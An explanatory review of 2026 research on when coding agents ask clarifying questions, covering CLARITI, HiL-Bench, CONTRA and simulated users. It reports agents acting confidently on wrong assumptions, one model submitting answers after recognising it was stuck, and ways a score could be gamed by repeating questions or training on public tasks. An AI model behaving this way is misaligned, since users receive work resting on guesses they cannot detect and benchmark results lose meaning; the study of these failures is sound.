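Ambig-SWE shows that answers to an agent's questions help, but it doesn't show which answers help. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, posted in April and accepted at ICML, and used the results to train CLARITI, a model that writes clarifying questions.

The CLARITI study began with 112 SWE-bench issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories: error information, expected behavior, implementation details, external references, reproduction steps, and software versions or environment. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 complete issues, leaving out one to three of these categories at a time. An agent built on the open model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

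To estimate how much each category contributed to success, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The value of one detail depends on which others the agent already has, so the method adds the details in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes.

In a made-up example, an agent solves 20% of issues when given neither the error message nor the software version, 36% when given only the error message, 24% when given only the version, and 44% when given both.

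| Order in which details arrive | Gain from error message | Gain from version |
|---|---|---|
| Error message first | 36 − 20 = 16 | 44 − 36 = 8 |
| Version first | 44 − 24 = 20 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 6 |

The two values add up to 24 points, the whole gain from having both.

The researchers had not run the agent on every combination of details, so they trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present and calculated the values from those predictions. Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behavior (0.057) and external references (0.036). A stack trace, one kind of error information, shows where the program failed, which narrows the agent's search.

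The confidence intervals overlap, so this ranking is statistically uncertain. The values also measure how strongly the predictions depended on each category, which is not quite the same as the category's effect on the agent.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people leave out error information and expected behavior, the two most commonly discussed categories. In its table, error information was missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behavior from 33%, but the text reverses these figures. This affects the paper's argument that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most important, and the argument loses its main example.

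### What makes a question answerable

A question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* used GPT-5 to classify questions as answerable, unanswerable, or redundant. A question is answerable if the full issue contains the answer but the shortened one does not, unanswerable if neither contains it, and redundant if the shortened issue already contains it.

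The researchers compared answerable and unanswerable questions written by GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano. The differences were modest, but answerable questions tended to ask for things that a user can see, copy or do:

| Tendency | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | The stack trace | The order in which internal components run |
| Ask for an exact value | Which Python version the user has | Which version would be best |
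| Keep the request small | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| Ask for something the user can do | The output of a test command | What would happen after a redesign |

As agents asked more questions, the success rate rose and then leveled off, while the share of answerable questions fell. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found something similar for agents that write database queries. When researchers told an agent to ask two questions, most of them addressed real ambiguities, but with a larger quota, a growing share of the extra questions were unimportant or impossible for the user to answer. When the agents decided for themselves how many questions to ask, they often stopped too early.

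### Training a model to ask fewer questions

CLARITI is based on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The researchers first trained it on 3,000 examples of incomplete issues with suitable questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several sets of questions for an issue and learns from their scores. Scoring each set by whether an agent went on to solve the issue would have required a full agent run every time. Instead, a larger language model judged the questions in four steps:

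1. What share asks for something the issue doesn't already say? If it is below half, the scoring stops here.
2. What share differs from the other questions in the set and from those the model recently asked about other issues? Again, the scoring stops if it is below half.
3. What share could the user answer from the full issue?
4. How important, on average, are the categories the questions ask about, according to weights based on the Shapley values?

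The reward is the average of the four scores. The order matters because the model could otherwise earn points for answerability by asking for information already in the issue.

One issue filed for the documentation tool Sphinx described unwanted spaces in PDF files. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. All three questions were answerable and none was redundant. The fourth score is 0.67, the average of the weights for error information (1.0), reproduction steps (0.42) and versions (0.59). If the questions also counted as fully distinct, the reward would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.92.

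The paper lists a second set of weights that follows the Shapley values more closely, but its reported importance scores fit the first set. In that first set, expected behavior counts 0.58 times as much as error information, compared with only 0.31 times in the Shapley estimates.

To test CLARITI, the researchers had the Seed OSS agent try to fix 250 shortened issues using the answers to CLARITI's questions. The table includes versions of CLARITI that received only part of the training.

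| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved, % | Answerable questions, % | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 33.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 37.3 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2 | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the importance reward | 32.0 | 39.0 | 2.2 |
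| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6 | | |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three issues out of 250. Error information was the subject of 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's, which may explain why it needed fewer. On one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

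The evidence on answerability is less clear. Success fell to 24.4% without that reward, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its input with useless text. But the share of answerable questions fell by only about three percentage points. The version before reinforcement learning asked a higher share of answerable questions than the finished model, yet it solved hardly more issues than an agent given no answers, so which questions a model asks, and how many, must also matter. Even the finished CLARITI asked mostly questions that the full issue could not answer.

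The weights also apply to whole categories of information. They cannot show whether the answer to a particular question would change the program.

### Simulated users and real people

Both studies rely on simulated users that answer immediately and know everything in the original issue. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user also knew which files to change, something many people who report bugs would not know.

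Real people often don't answer questions about bug reports. Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010), in *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, read 600 reports from the Eclipse and Mozilla software projects and found that 32% of 940 questions got no response, rising to 38% for questions about missing information, such as steps to reproduce the bug. Half of the questions addressed to Mozilla's users went unanswered. About a third of the responses came within an hour and four-fifths within a day. People who have just given an agent a task probably answer faster than volunteers on a public bug tracker, but an agent may still have to wait or continue without an answer.

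Simulated users also tend to be more helpful than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which shares three authors with Ambig-SWE, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers of an airline or a shop. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who gave more information up front and complained less. The researchers caution that this may not hold for coding. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used similar tasks and found that success varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulation overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated them on hard ones.

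The evidence from coding is mixed on how closely simulated users resemble real ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), one simulated user included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. In one session, the real user complained that the display was "just like not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix in which file. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones, mistaking the simulated user for the real one in 46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This simulator may be better, but a convincing simulated user can still give the agent more information than a real user would.

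Simulated users can also know too little. The one in CLARITI's tests could only repeat what was in the issue, while a real person can run a command and report the result, so some questions that counted as unanswerable would get an answer in practice. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that real users may also have expectations they never state, or change their minds during a task. Real users also correct agents without being asked. In the real coding sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back in nearly half of turns, so an agent that fails to ask may still be corrected later, which the Hidden setting does not allow.

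These objections do not affect the findings on whether a model notices a gap, or the fall from 43.8% to 23.7% when details are missing, because neither depends on who would answer. The measured gain from asking does depend on it, and is probably too high for users who answer late, vaguely or not at all. CLARITI and GPT-5 faced the same simulated user, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but CLARITI was trained with rewards for questions that this kind of user can answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a small, varied set of tasks with real people to see whether the conclusions hold. Neither Ambig-SWE nor CLARITI included such a check.

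## Gaps discovered halfway through the work: HiL-Bench

In Ambig-SWE, the request was vague, so an agent could notice the problem before opening a file. Other gaps become visible only during the work. An agent may have to search a database to learn that a term in the request is undefined, or read several files to find that two requirements conflict. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models.

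The HiL-Bench paper criticizes ordinary coding benchmarks for supplying a complete specification and scoring only the finished program. If a requirement is missing, an agent that guesses it correctly scores the same as one that asked. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about tests of factual knowledge. If a specification has two equally likely readings, an agent that always picks one without asking will be right half the time. A benchmark would score that as partial success, but the person relying on the agent can't tell which programs are wrong.

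Ambig-SWE had already tested whether agents notice missing information, so Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) go too far when they write in *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the work, that no benchmark had measured this failure before. HiL-Bench does add tasks that each have more than one gap, most of them hidden until the agent explores, and a score that drops when the agent asks needless questions.

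### Gaps that an agent cannot guess

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in coding and half in databases. The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent makes changes to real software projects. The database tasks come from BIRD, in which an agent answers a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Human experts inserted three to five gaps, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers, into each task, for a total of 1,131.

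| Type of gap | Share, % | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42 | The agent must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how short a quick stop is |
| Ambiguous request | 36 | The agent must select "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently |
| Contradiction | 22 | The question is about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California |

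The pit-stop question shows why exploration matters. An agent reading it could reasonably expect the database to define "quick", either in its column descriptions or in the accompanying business notes. The agent has to check both before it can tell that the limit is missing and that it has to ask.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria. For example, it had to be realistic and prevent a correct solution, and its answer could not appear anywhere the agent might look. The answer also had to be hard to guess. Trinh and colleagues rejected common defaults such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would try those first.

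Each HiL-Bench task then had to meet two conditions. The models used for the check could pass it at most 5% of the time when they had no way to ask questions, and at least one model had to pass it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. Most failures between those two levels should therefore come from missing answers rather than a lack of programming skill.

To confirm that the gaps were hidden, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It could still ask questions, but it found only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the request.

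### A simulated human with a list of answers

The agent asks questions with a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of these gaps, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

This is more rigid than the simulated users in Ambig-SWE, but it makes the scoring repeatable. The agent also has to ask specific questions. "How many seconds counts as a quick pit stop?" should get an answer, while "Is anything here unclear?" should not, although a helpful colleague might answer both. A question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one.

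The tool also makes mistakes. It accepted 91% of the questions that humans judged valid, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid. If an agent asked one good question about each of four gaps, and the tool's errors were independent, the agent would get all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). It could rephrase a rejected question, but the original would still count against it.

A sensible question about something that isn't on the list would do the same. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026) uses a similar score for a system that helps people write requests, but it counts valid questions of this kind separately instead of treating them as errors.

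### Ask-F1 and the agent that asks 50 questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1, which is the F1 of question precision and question recall. They call question recall "blocker recall".

In the HiL-Bench paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its blocker recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its question precision is 4/50, or 8%.

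Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5%

Trinh and colleagues say this design prevents agents from gaming the score by asking lots of questions. It does penalize useless questions, but precision counts questions rather than gaps, so a relevant question counts again each time the agent repeats it. If the agent in the example asked one of its good questions 50 more times, its precision would rise to 54/100 and its Ask-F1 to about 64%. There is no sign that any model did this, and the researchers penalized repeats when they used a related score for training.

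### April 2026: good programmers that missed the gaps

The first results, published in April 2026, covered four models running in SWE-agent, a research harness. Each model tried every task three times and passed a task if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@3.

| Tasks and model | Passed with all answers supplied, % | Passed when it had to ask, % | Blocker recall, % | Question precision, % | Ask-F1, % |
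|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Coding, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
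| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models passed 67% to 91% of the tasks when given all the answers, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide whether to ask.

The pass rate falls by more than the share of gaps the models missed, because missing a single gap is usually enough to fail. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, roughly Claude Opus 4.6's recall on the database tasks, it will find all four gaps in a task about 14% of the time. Given three independent attempts, it will find all four at least once about 36% of the time. Opus's actual pass rate was 39%. A modest improvement in recall could therefore produce a large rise in the pass rate.

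Ask-F1 is also a poor predictor of success on the coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but passed the most tasks. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per task, most of which didn't address a gap, while GPT-5.4 asked 1.8, about half of which did. Wasted questions lower Ask-F1, but they don't prevent an agent from solving the task.

All the models except GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 found far fewer gaps in the coding tasks than in the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with a plausible default without detecting it. Database questions more often depend on local definitions, which are harder to assume.

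### How GPT, Claude and Gemini failed

To find out why the agents failed, the researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. They checked samples by hand, but their main reliability statistic is how often the classifier agreed with itself, which doesn't show that its classifications were correct.

The two GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. On database tasks, wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures when they could not ask. Giving them `ask_human` changed little, since a model that doesn't notice a problem has no reason to ask about it. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find "mentorship badges" but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another, it used the column `economic_resilience`, although it had been told in the notes provided that the database had no such column.

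Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but didn't resolve it. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models while exploring, and often never took the decisive step. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of its "alignment" failures, where an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. But that figure comes from only 20 database failures, all in runs where Claude couldn't ask anyone. When it had a tool for asking, the share was 40% (8 of 20), which is better evidence that it failed to ask when it was unsure.

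Gemini 3.1 Pro asked plenty of questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, but many were too broad to get an answer. Without the tool for asking questions, it often stalled before running a query. With the tool, its stalls fell from 28 to 3 and its wrong calls from 19 to 14. Wrong calls rose from 38% to 82% of its tool-use errors only because the stalls had nearly disappeared. The researchers conclude that asking prompted Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly, though the counts look better for Gemini than that conclusion suggests.

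Trinh and colleagues describe these patterns as stable properties of each model family. A longer table in the paper, which includes newer models, gives reason to doubt that, because the pattern of rarely asking did not last from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found 55% of the gaps in coding tasks, twice as many as GPT-5.4, and passed 32% of those tasks, up from 1%.

### Training a model to ask

The researchers also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with reinforcement learning. They used 120 tasks from one domain at a time and kept 30 tasks per domain for testing. Ask-F1 gives only one score at the end of an attempt, so they replaced it with a reward that also responds to each question:

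1. A question that targets a listed gap earns 0.3 points.
2. A question that is irrelevant, or repeats one already answered, costs 0.1 points.
3. At the end, the model earns the share of the gaps it found, up to 1 point.

Suppose a task has four gaps and the model asks five questions. Three of the questions each find a different gap, and the other two are useless. The model earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45 points. It gets no points for solving the task itself.

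This reward encourages asking even when the model is fairly sure that a question is useless. With four gaps, finding one more adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, while a miss loses 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. Such a low threshold may be good for teaching a model that hardly asks at all, but a busy person would probably want a higher one.

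The table shows the results, which *HiL-Bench* gives in a chart. All the figures are percentages.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1, trained on the other domain | Ask-F1, trained on the same domain | Passed before training | Passed, trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18 | 30 | 46 | 11 | 24 |
| Coding | 4 | 12 | 21 | 1 | 7 |

Training on one domain raised both question precision and blocker recall in that domain, so the model was not just asking more often. The training also helped in the other domain. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it".

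The test sets are too small to support much confidence in the size of the gains. With 30 tasks, the rise in the pass rate amounts to about four database tasks and two coding tasks. The transfer may also have a simpler explanation. In both domains, the model used the same tool and every task had three to five gaps, so it may have learned that such tasks always have gaps worth asking about. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether the trained model stops asking when a task has no gaps.

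A separate study suggests that rewarding good questions can help more widely, at least for databases. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward based on the F1 of its questions. Its precision and recall rose on all six datasets, but the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

### The same models in Codex and Claude Code

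Most developers use commercial harnesses rather than SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. The same models had passed 29% and 27% in SWE-agent.

Both commercial harnesses have their own tool for asking the user, but the agents rarely used it. One reason is that some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code, which is when many of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear.

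The researchers then added the `ask_human` tool and much stronger instructions to ask. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Similar wording raised Claude Code's average by only about one question.

Claude Code responded better when the researchers closed a loophole in their instruction. The original instruction was to ask about anything the agent could not resolve from the code, and Claude Code often decided that the code already implied an answer. The new instruction was not to rely even on answers implied by the code. This works on HiL-Bench because the code never contains the answers. In an ordinary project the code often does, and an agent with the same instruction would ask the user about things it could have looked up.

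### From 10% to 80% on Scale's leaderboard

Scale has kept testing new models. As of December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks more than 40 systems, nearly all of them running in SWE-agent:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 |
| GPT 5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
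| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.67 |

The ranking's score is unlabeled, but it is almost certainly pass@3. Most of the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for Muse Wonder. GPT 5.4's score of 9.67 is also close to its combined pass rate in the paper (9%) and far from its Ask-F1 (34%).

These scores are comparable only with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 here but has a combined pass rate of 24% in the paper, so Scale has probably changed the test or the way it runs the models. The text on the leaderboard page is long out of date and still calls Opus 4.6 the best model, with 24%.

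The top three models are too close to rank with confidence, since each score has a margin of error of more than four points. The top model comes from Meta, whose chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, came from Scale (Kahn, 2026). This connection is not evidence of favoritism, and rival companies' models score nearly as high, but a ranking by an outside group would be more convincing.

Even so, the best models on the list now pass almost four in five tasks, whereas a leading model from early 2026 passed fewer than one in ten.

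Better programming explains some of the rise. GPT-5.4 failed a third of the coding tasks even when given all the answers, whereas Scale Labs reported in October that the best agents solve about 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark those tasks came from. But programming skill alone can't explain most of the rise, because the models Scale used to check the tasks passed almost none of them without the answers. To pass four tasks in five, an agent has to find the gaps, ask about them and use what it learns.

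Familiarity with the test may also explain the score, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Memorization can't account for all of it, because even if Muse Wonder had memorized every public task, it would still have had to pass at least 39 of the 100 private ones. But a developer could also train a model on the public tasks. Trinh and colleagues needed only 120 tasks to more than double a small model's Ask-F1 on databases. Scale lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but that rule does little to protect tasks that anyone can download.

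### Skill at asking and restraint in asking

A high score shows that an agent can find gaps when it has good reason to look for them. The system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and instructs it to ask about anything it can't resolve alone. The `ask_human` tool answers immediately, however many questions the agent asks. In Ambig-SWE, the wording of the instructions strongly affected whether models asked, and the results from Codex and Claude Code show the same for newer models. It is unknown how the leading models of December would do in those harnesses with default settings.

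Pass@3, the score used for the ranking, also doesn't penalize needless questions, though Ask-F1 does. An agent that asked 20 questions per task could rank first if it found the gaps and wrote the right program.

The design of the gaps also makes the decision easier. An agent that notices a gap in HiL-Bench should always ask, because every gap matters and neither a guess nor a search will fill it. HiL-Bench excludes the less clear-cut gaps that often come up in ordinary work. For example, if a request doesn't say how many times to retry a failed connection, three is usually a reasonable choice, and an agent can mention it at the end instead of interrupting.

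*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, tests part of what is missing. Its requests leave out some details that are in the user's history and others that the agent can get only by asking. By default, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the details it had to ask for, and between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. With a separate clarification phase, the agents found more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary.

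HiL-Bench can't detect the most basic failure of restraint, asking when nothing is missing, because every one of its tasks has at least three gaps. An agent that asks five questions about every task wouldn't lower its pass rate, but on a complete request all five would waste the user's time. Only a benchmark that includes complete requests, as *CONTRA* does, can count these unnecessary questions.

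## Asking only what would change the program: CONTRA

*CONTRA* introduces a method of the same name meant to limit questions to those whose answers would change what the program does. The method requires no training, so developers can apply it to an existing model.

### Deleted sentences and complete tasks

The researchers tested CONTRA on tasks from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that largely the same group at Peking University had published three months earlier. Its tasks are based on programming-contest problems, which normally include every rule a solver needs. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem and wrote a reference question and answer for each deletion, producing 419 underspecified tasks with 690 gaps.

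At each step, the model either asks one question or submits its program. GPT-4o compares the question with the reference questions. If the question matches one, the model gets the answer; otherwise, the benchmark replies that there is no ambiguity on that point.

In the first results, most models asked too few questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task, although tasks averaged 1.65 gaps, and letting it reason first lowered its average to 0.24. On tasks with two gaps, no model found both more than 8% of the time. Three models always asked about missing numerical precision, but none asked about a missing comparison rule, such as how to break a tie, more than 12.5% of the time.

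The CONTRA experiment adds 80 complete tasks, on which any question lowers the agent's question precision. Like HiL-Bench, *ClarEval* has no such tasks. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used it to test agents on 2,250 ambiguous tasks. The best agent's first reply covered 87% of the key questions, but that agent might also have asked questions about a complete request.

### How CONTRA chooses its questions

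CONTRA starts with a long list of questions and shortens it in stages:

1. The model lists possible questions over several rounds. In each round it searches twice, once with the current list in view and once without. It stops after two rounds that add nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
2. It writes two plausible answers to each question. Both must fit the request, and they must differ only on the point in question.
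3. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behavior and questions that the request already answers. To drop a question as already answered, it must quote the text that settles it.
4. It writes three programs for each answer, and at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers.
5. CONTRA runs all six programs on every input. If at least two of the three programs for an answer give the same output, that is the answer's majority output. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers have different majority outputs on at least one input.
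6. The model asks one of the remaining questions, reads the reply and decides whether another question is still necessary. It can ask at most five.

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a list of players with their scores and returns the names of the top three, but doesn't say what to do if two players tie for third place. The function could include everyone who ties for third, or it could return exactly three names, choosing whoever comes first in the list. The table shows two of the inputs, and one of the six programs has a bug.

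| Scores | Output of the programs that keep ties | Output of the programs that return three names | Do the majorities differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 90, Ben 80, Cal 70, Dee 60 | Ana, Ben, Cal (all three programs) | Ana, Ben, Cal (all three programs) | No |
| Ana 90, Ben 80, Cal 70, Dee 70 | Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee (two programs); Ana, Ben, Dee (one program) | Ana, Ben, Cal (all three programs) | Yes |

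CONTRA keeps this question because of the second input, and the bug makes no difference because the other two programs outvote the buggy one. If no input had included a tie for third place, CONTRA would have dropped a good question. It would rightly drop a question about which sorting algorithm to use, since the output is the same either way.

A question can pass this check without mattering to the user. For example, the answer might determine whether a function returns an empty list or `None` when there are no players. That question passes because the outputs differ, even if the function will never be called with no players.

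### When programs disagree by accident or agree on a mistake

Running programs to find ambiguity is an older idea. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had a model write several programs from the same request without telling it which reading to follow. If the programs gave different outputs for any input, it treated the request as ambiguous and had the model write questions based on the differences. For example, if a request says only to sort a list, some programs may use ascending order and others descending, so the model asks which order the user wants.

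When ten people answered ClarifyGPT's questions in one experiment, GPT-4's success rate on short Python problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. But the participants could see tests with the expected outputs, so their answers were probably more accurate than ordinary users' would be.

Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug. Suppose a request is clear, and each program has an independent 90% chance of handling a tricky input correctly. Five programs will all be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a bug could trigger an unnecessary question in about 41% of cases. For bugs to trigger an unnecessary question in CONTRA, at least two of the three programs for one answer would have to make the same mistake. Under the same assumptions, this would happen less than 6% of the time.

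Conversely, a model may misread a request the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the maximum value in a list of numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. Because its programs gave the same results, a method like ClarifyGPT would not generate a clarifying question.

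When Richter and Papadakis simulated such a method with GPT-4.1-mini, the model returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11% to 50% of underspecified tasks, depending on the benchmark. On contest problems, it settled on a single wrong program about as often when the description was complete, so many of those failures probably occurred because the problems were too hard for it.

CONTRA reduces this risk by telling the model which reading each program should follow. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tested a similar approach on 40 tasks with one known gap each. The approach found an input that separated the two intended readings for 92.5% of the gaps. However, a difference in output may not come from the point in question, because the two programs may also differ in other ways.

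Ask-or-Assume, the system from *Ask or Assume?*, uses a separate agent to look for gaps. It doesn't run programs to choose its questions, so how much it asks depends on the underlying model's judgment. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study's revised version, the system solved the same share of incomplete bug reports with Kimi K2.6 as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude asked questions on 69% of tasks, with an average of 3.1 questions on those tasks, while Kimi asked on 87% and averaged 8.7.

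### CONTRA against three other methods

The CONTRA experiment compared these methods using four models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In "direct prompting", the model decides for itself whether to ask. The F1 score is similar to HiL-Bench's Ask-F1, except that an agent gets no credit for repeating a good question.

| Method | Precision, average, % | Recall, average, % | F1, average, % | Precision, GPT-5.5, % | Recall, GPT-5.5, % | F1, GPT-5.5, % |
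|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 | 59.3 | 15.1 | 24.1 |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 | 34.3 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 | 50.2 | 36.7 | 42.4 |

CONTRA had the best F1 with every model. For GPT-5.5, the percentages imply that direct prompting produced about 176 questions across all 499 tasks and found 104 of the 690 gaps, while CONTRA asked about 505 questions, or about one per task, and found 253 gaps. Nearly half of the additional questions found a gap.

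A separate test compared CONTRA with two harnesses, all running the open model Qwen3.8-27B:

| System | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % | Complete tasks on which it asked, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.9 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| OpenHands | 14.3 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 32.5 |
| CONTRA | 19.1 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 5.0 |

OpenHands asked unnecessary questions on 26 of the 80 complete tasks, and the other two systems did so on 4 each. Claude Code and OpenHands have nearly the same F1, so this difference appears only in the last column. The test didn't measure how well Claude Code asks questions with Anthropic's own models. CONTRA did much worse with Qwen than with the four other models, so it can't make up for a weak model.

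### The cheaper checks helped more

CONTRA's most distinctive step, running six programs, contributed less than some of the cheaper ones. The researchers removed one step at a time with GPT-5-mini:

| Version of CONTRA | Precision, % | Recall, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36.2 | 34.6 | 35.4 |
| Without running programs | 28.0 | 38.9 | 32.6 |
| Without the relevance check | 31.3 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
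| Without checking whether the request already answers the question | 26.5 | 32.4 | 29.1 |
| Without reconsidering after each reply | 21.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

Even without running any programs, CONTRA scored far above ClarifyGPT, the best rival method with this model, which scored 19.9%. An agent could therefore get much of the benefit by rereading the request before each question and reconsidering its list after each reply.

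Mitsui's results also suggest that choosing which questions to ask is harder than thinking of them. When a model reviewed a request for possible ambiguities, it named the known gap in all 30 reviews, but only 17% of the points it listed concerned that gap.

### Better questions, but few additional correct programs

CONTRA's better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of CONTRA's final programs passed the tests, compared with 64.0% for ClarifyGPT and 62.5% for direct prompting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 57.3% for CONTRA and 56.1% for direct prompting. All the reported pass rates fit a set of 328 tasks. If that was the number, CONTRA beat the next-best method by two programs with GPT-5.5 and by four with Gemini.

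One possible reason is that the models often guessed the missing rule correctly. They may have seen the original text in training, as with the public bug reports in Ambig-SWE.

All four models also ran at low reasoning effort. Reasoning did little to improve questions in Fang and colleagues' tests, but those tests used older models. Models have improved greatly on HiL-Bench since GPT-5.5, so CONTRA may give newer ones a smaller advantage over direct prompting.

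### What the reference questions miss

GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on a sample when matching questions to the reference list (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the list is probably a larger source of error than GPT-4o's matching.

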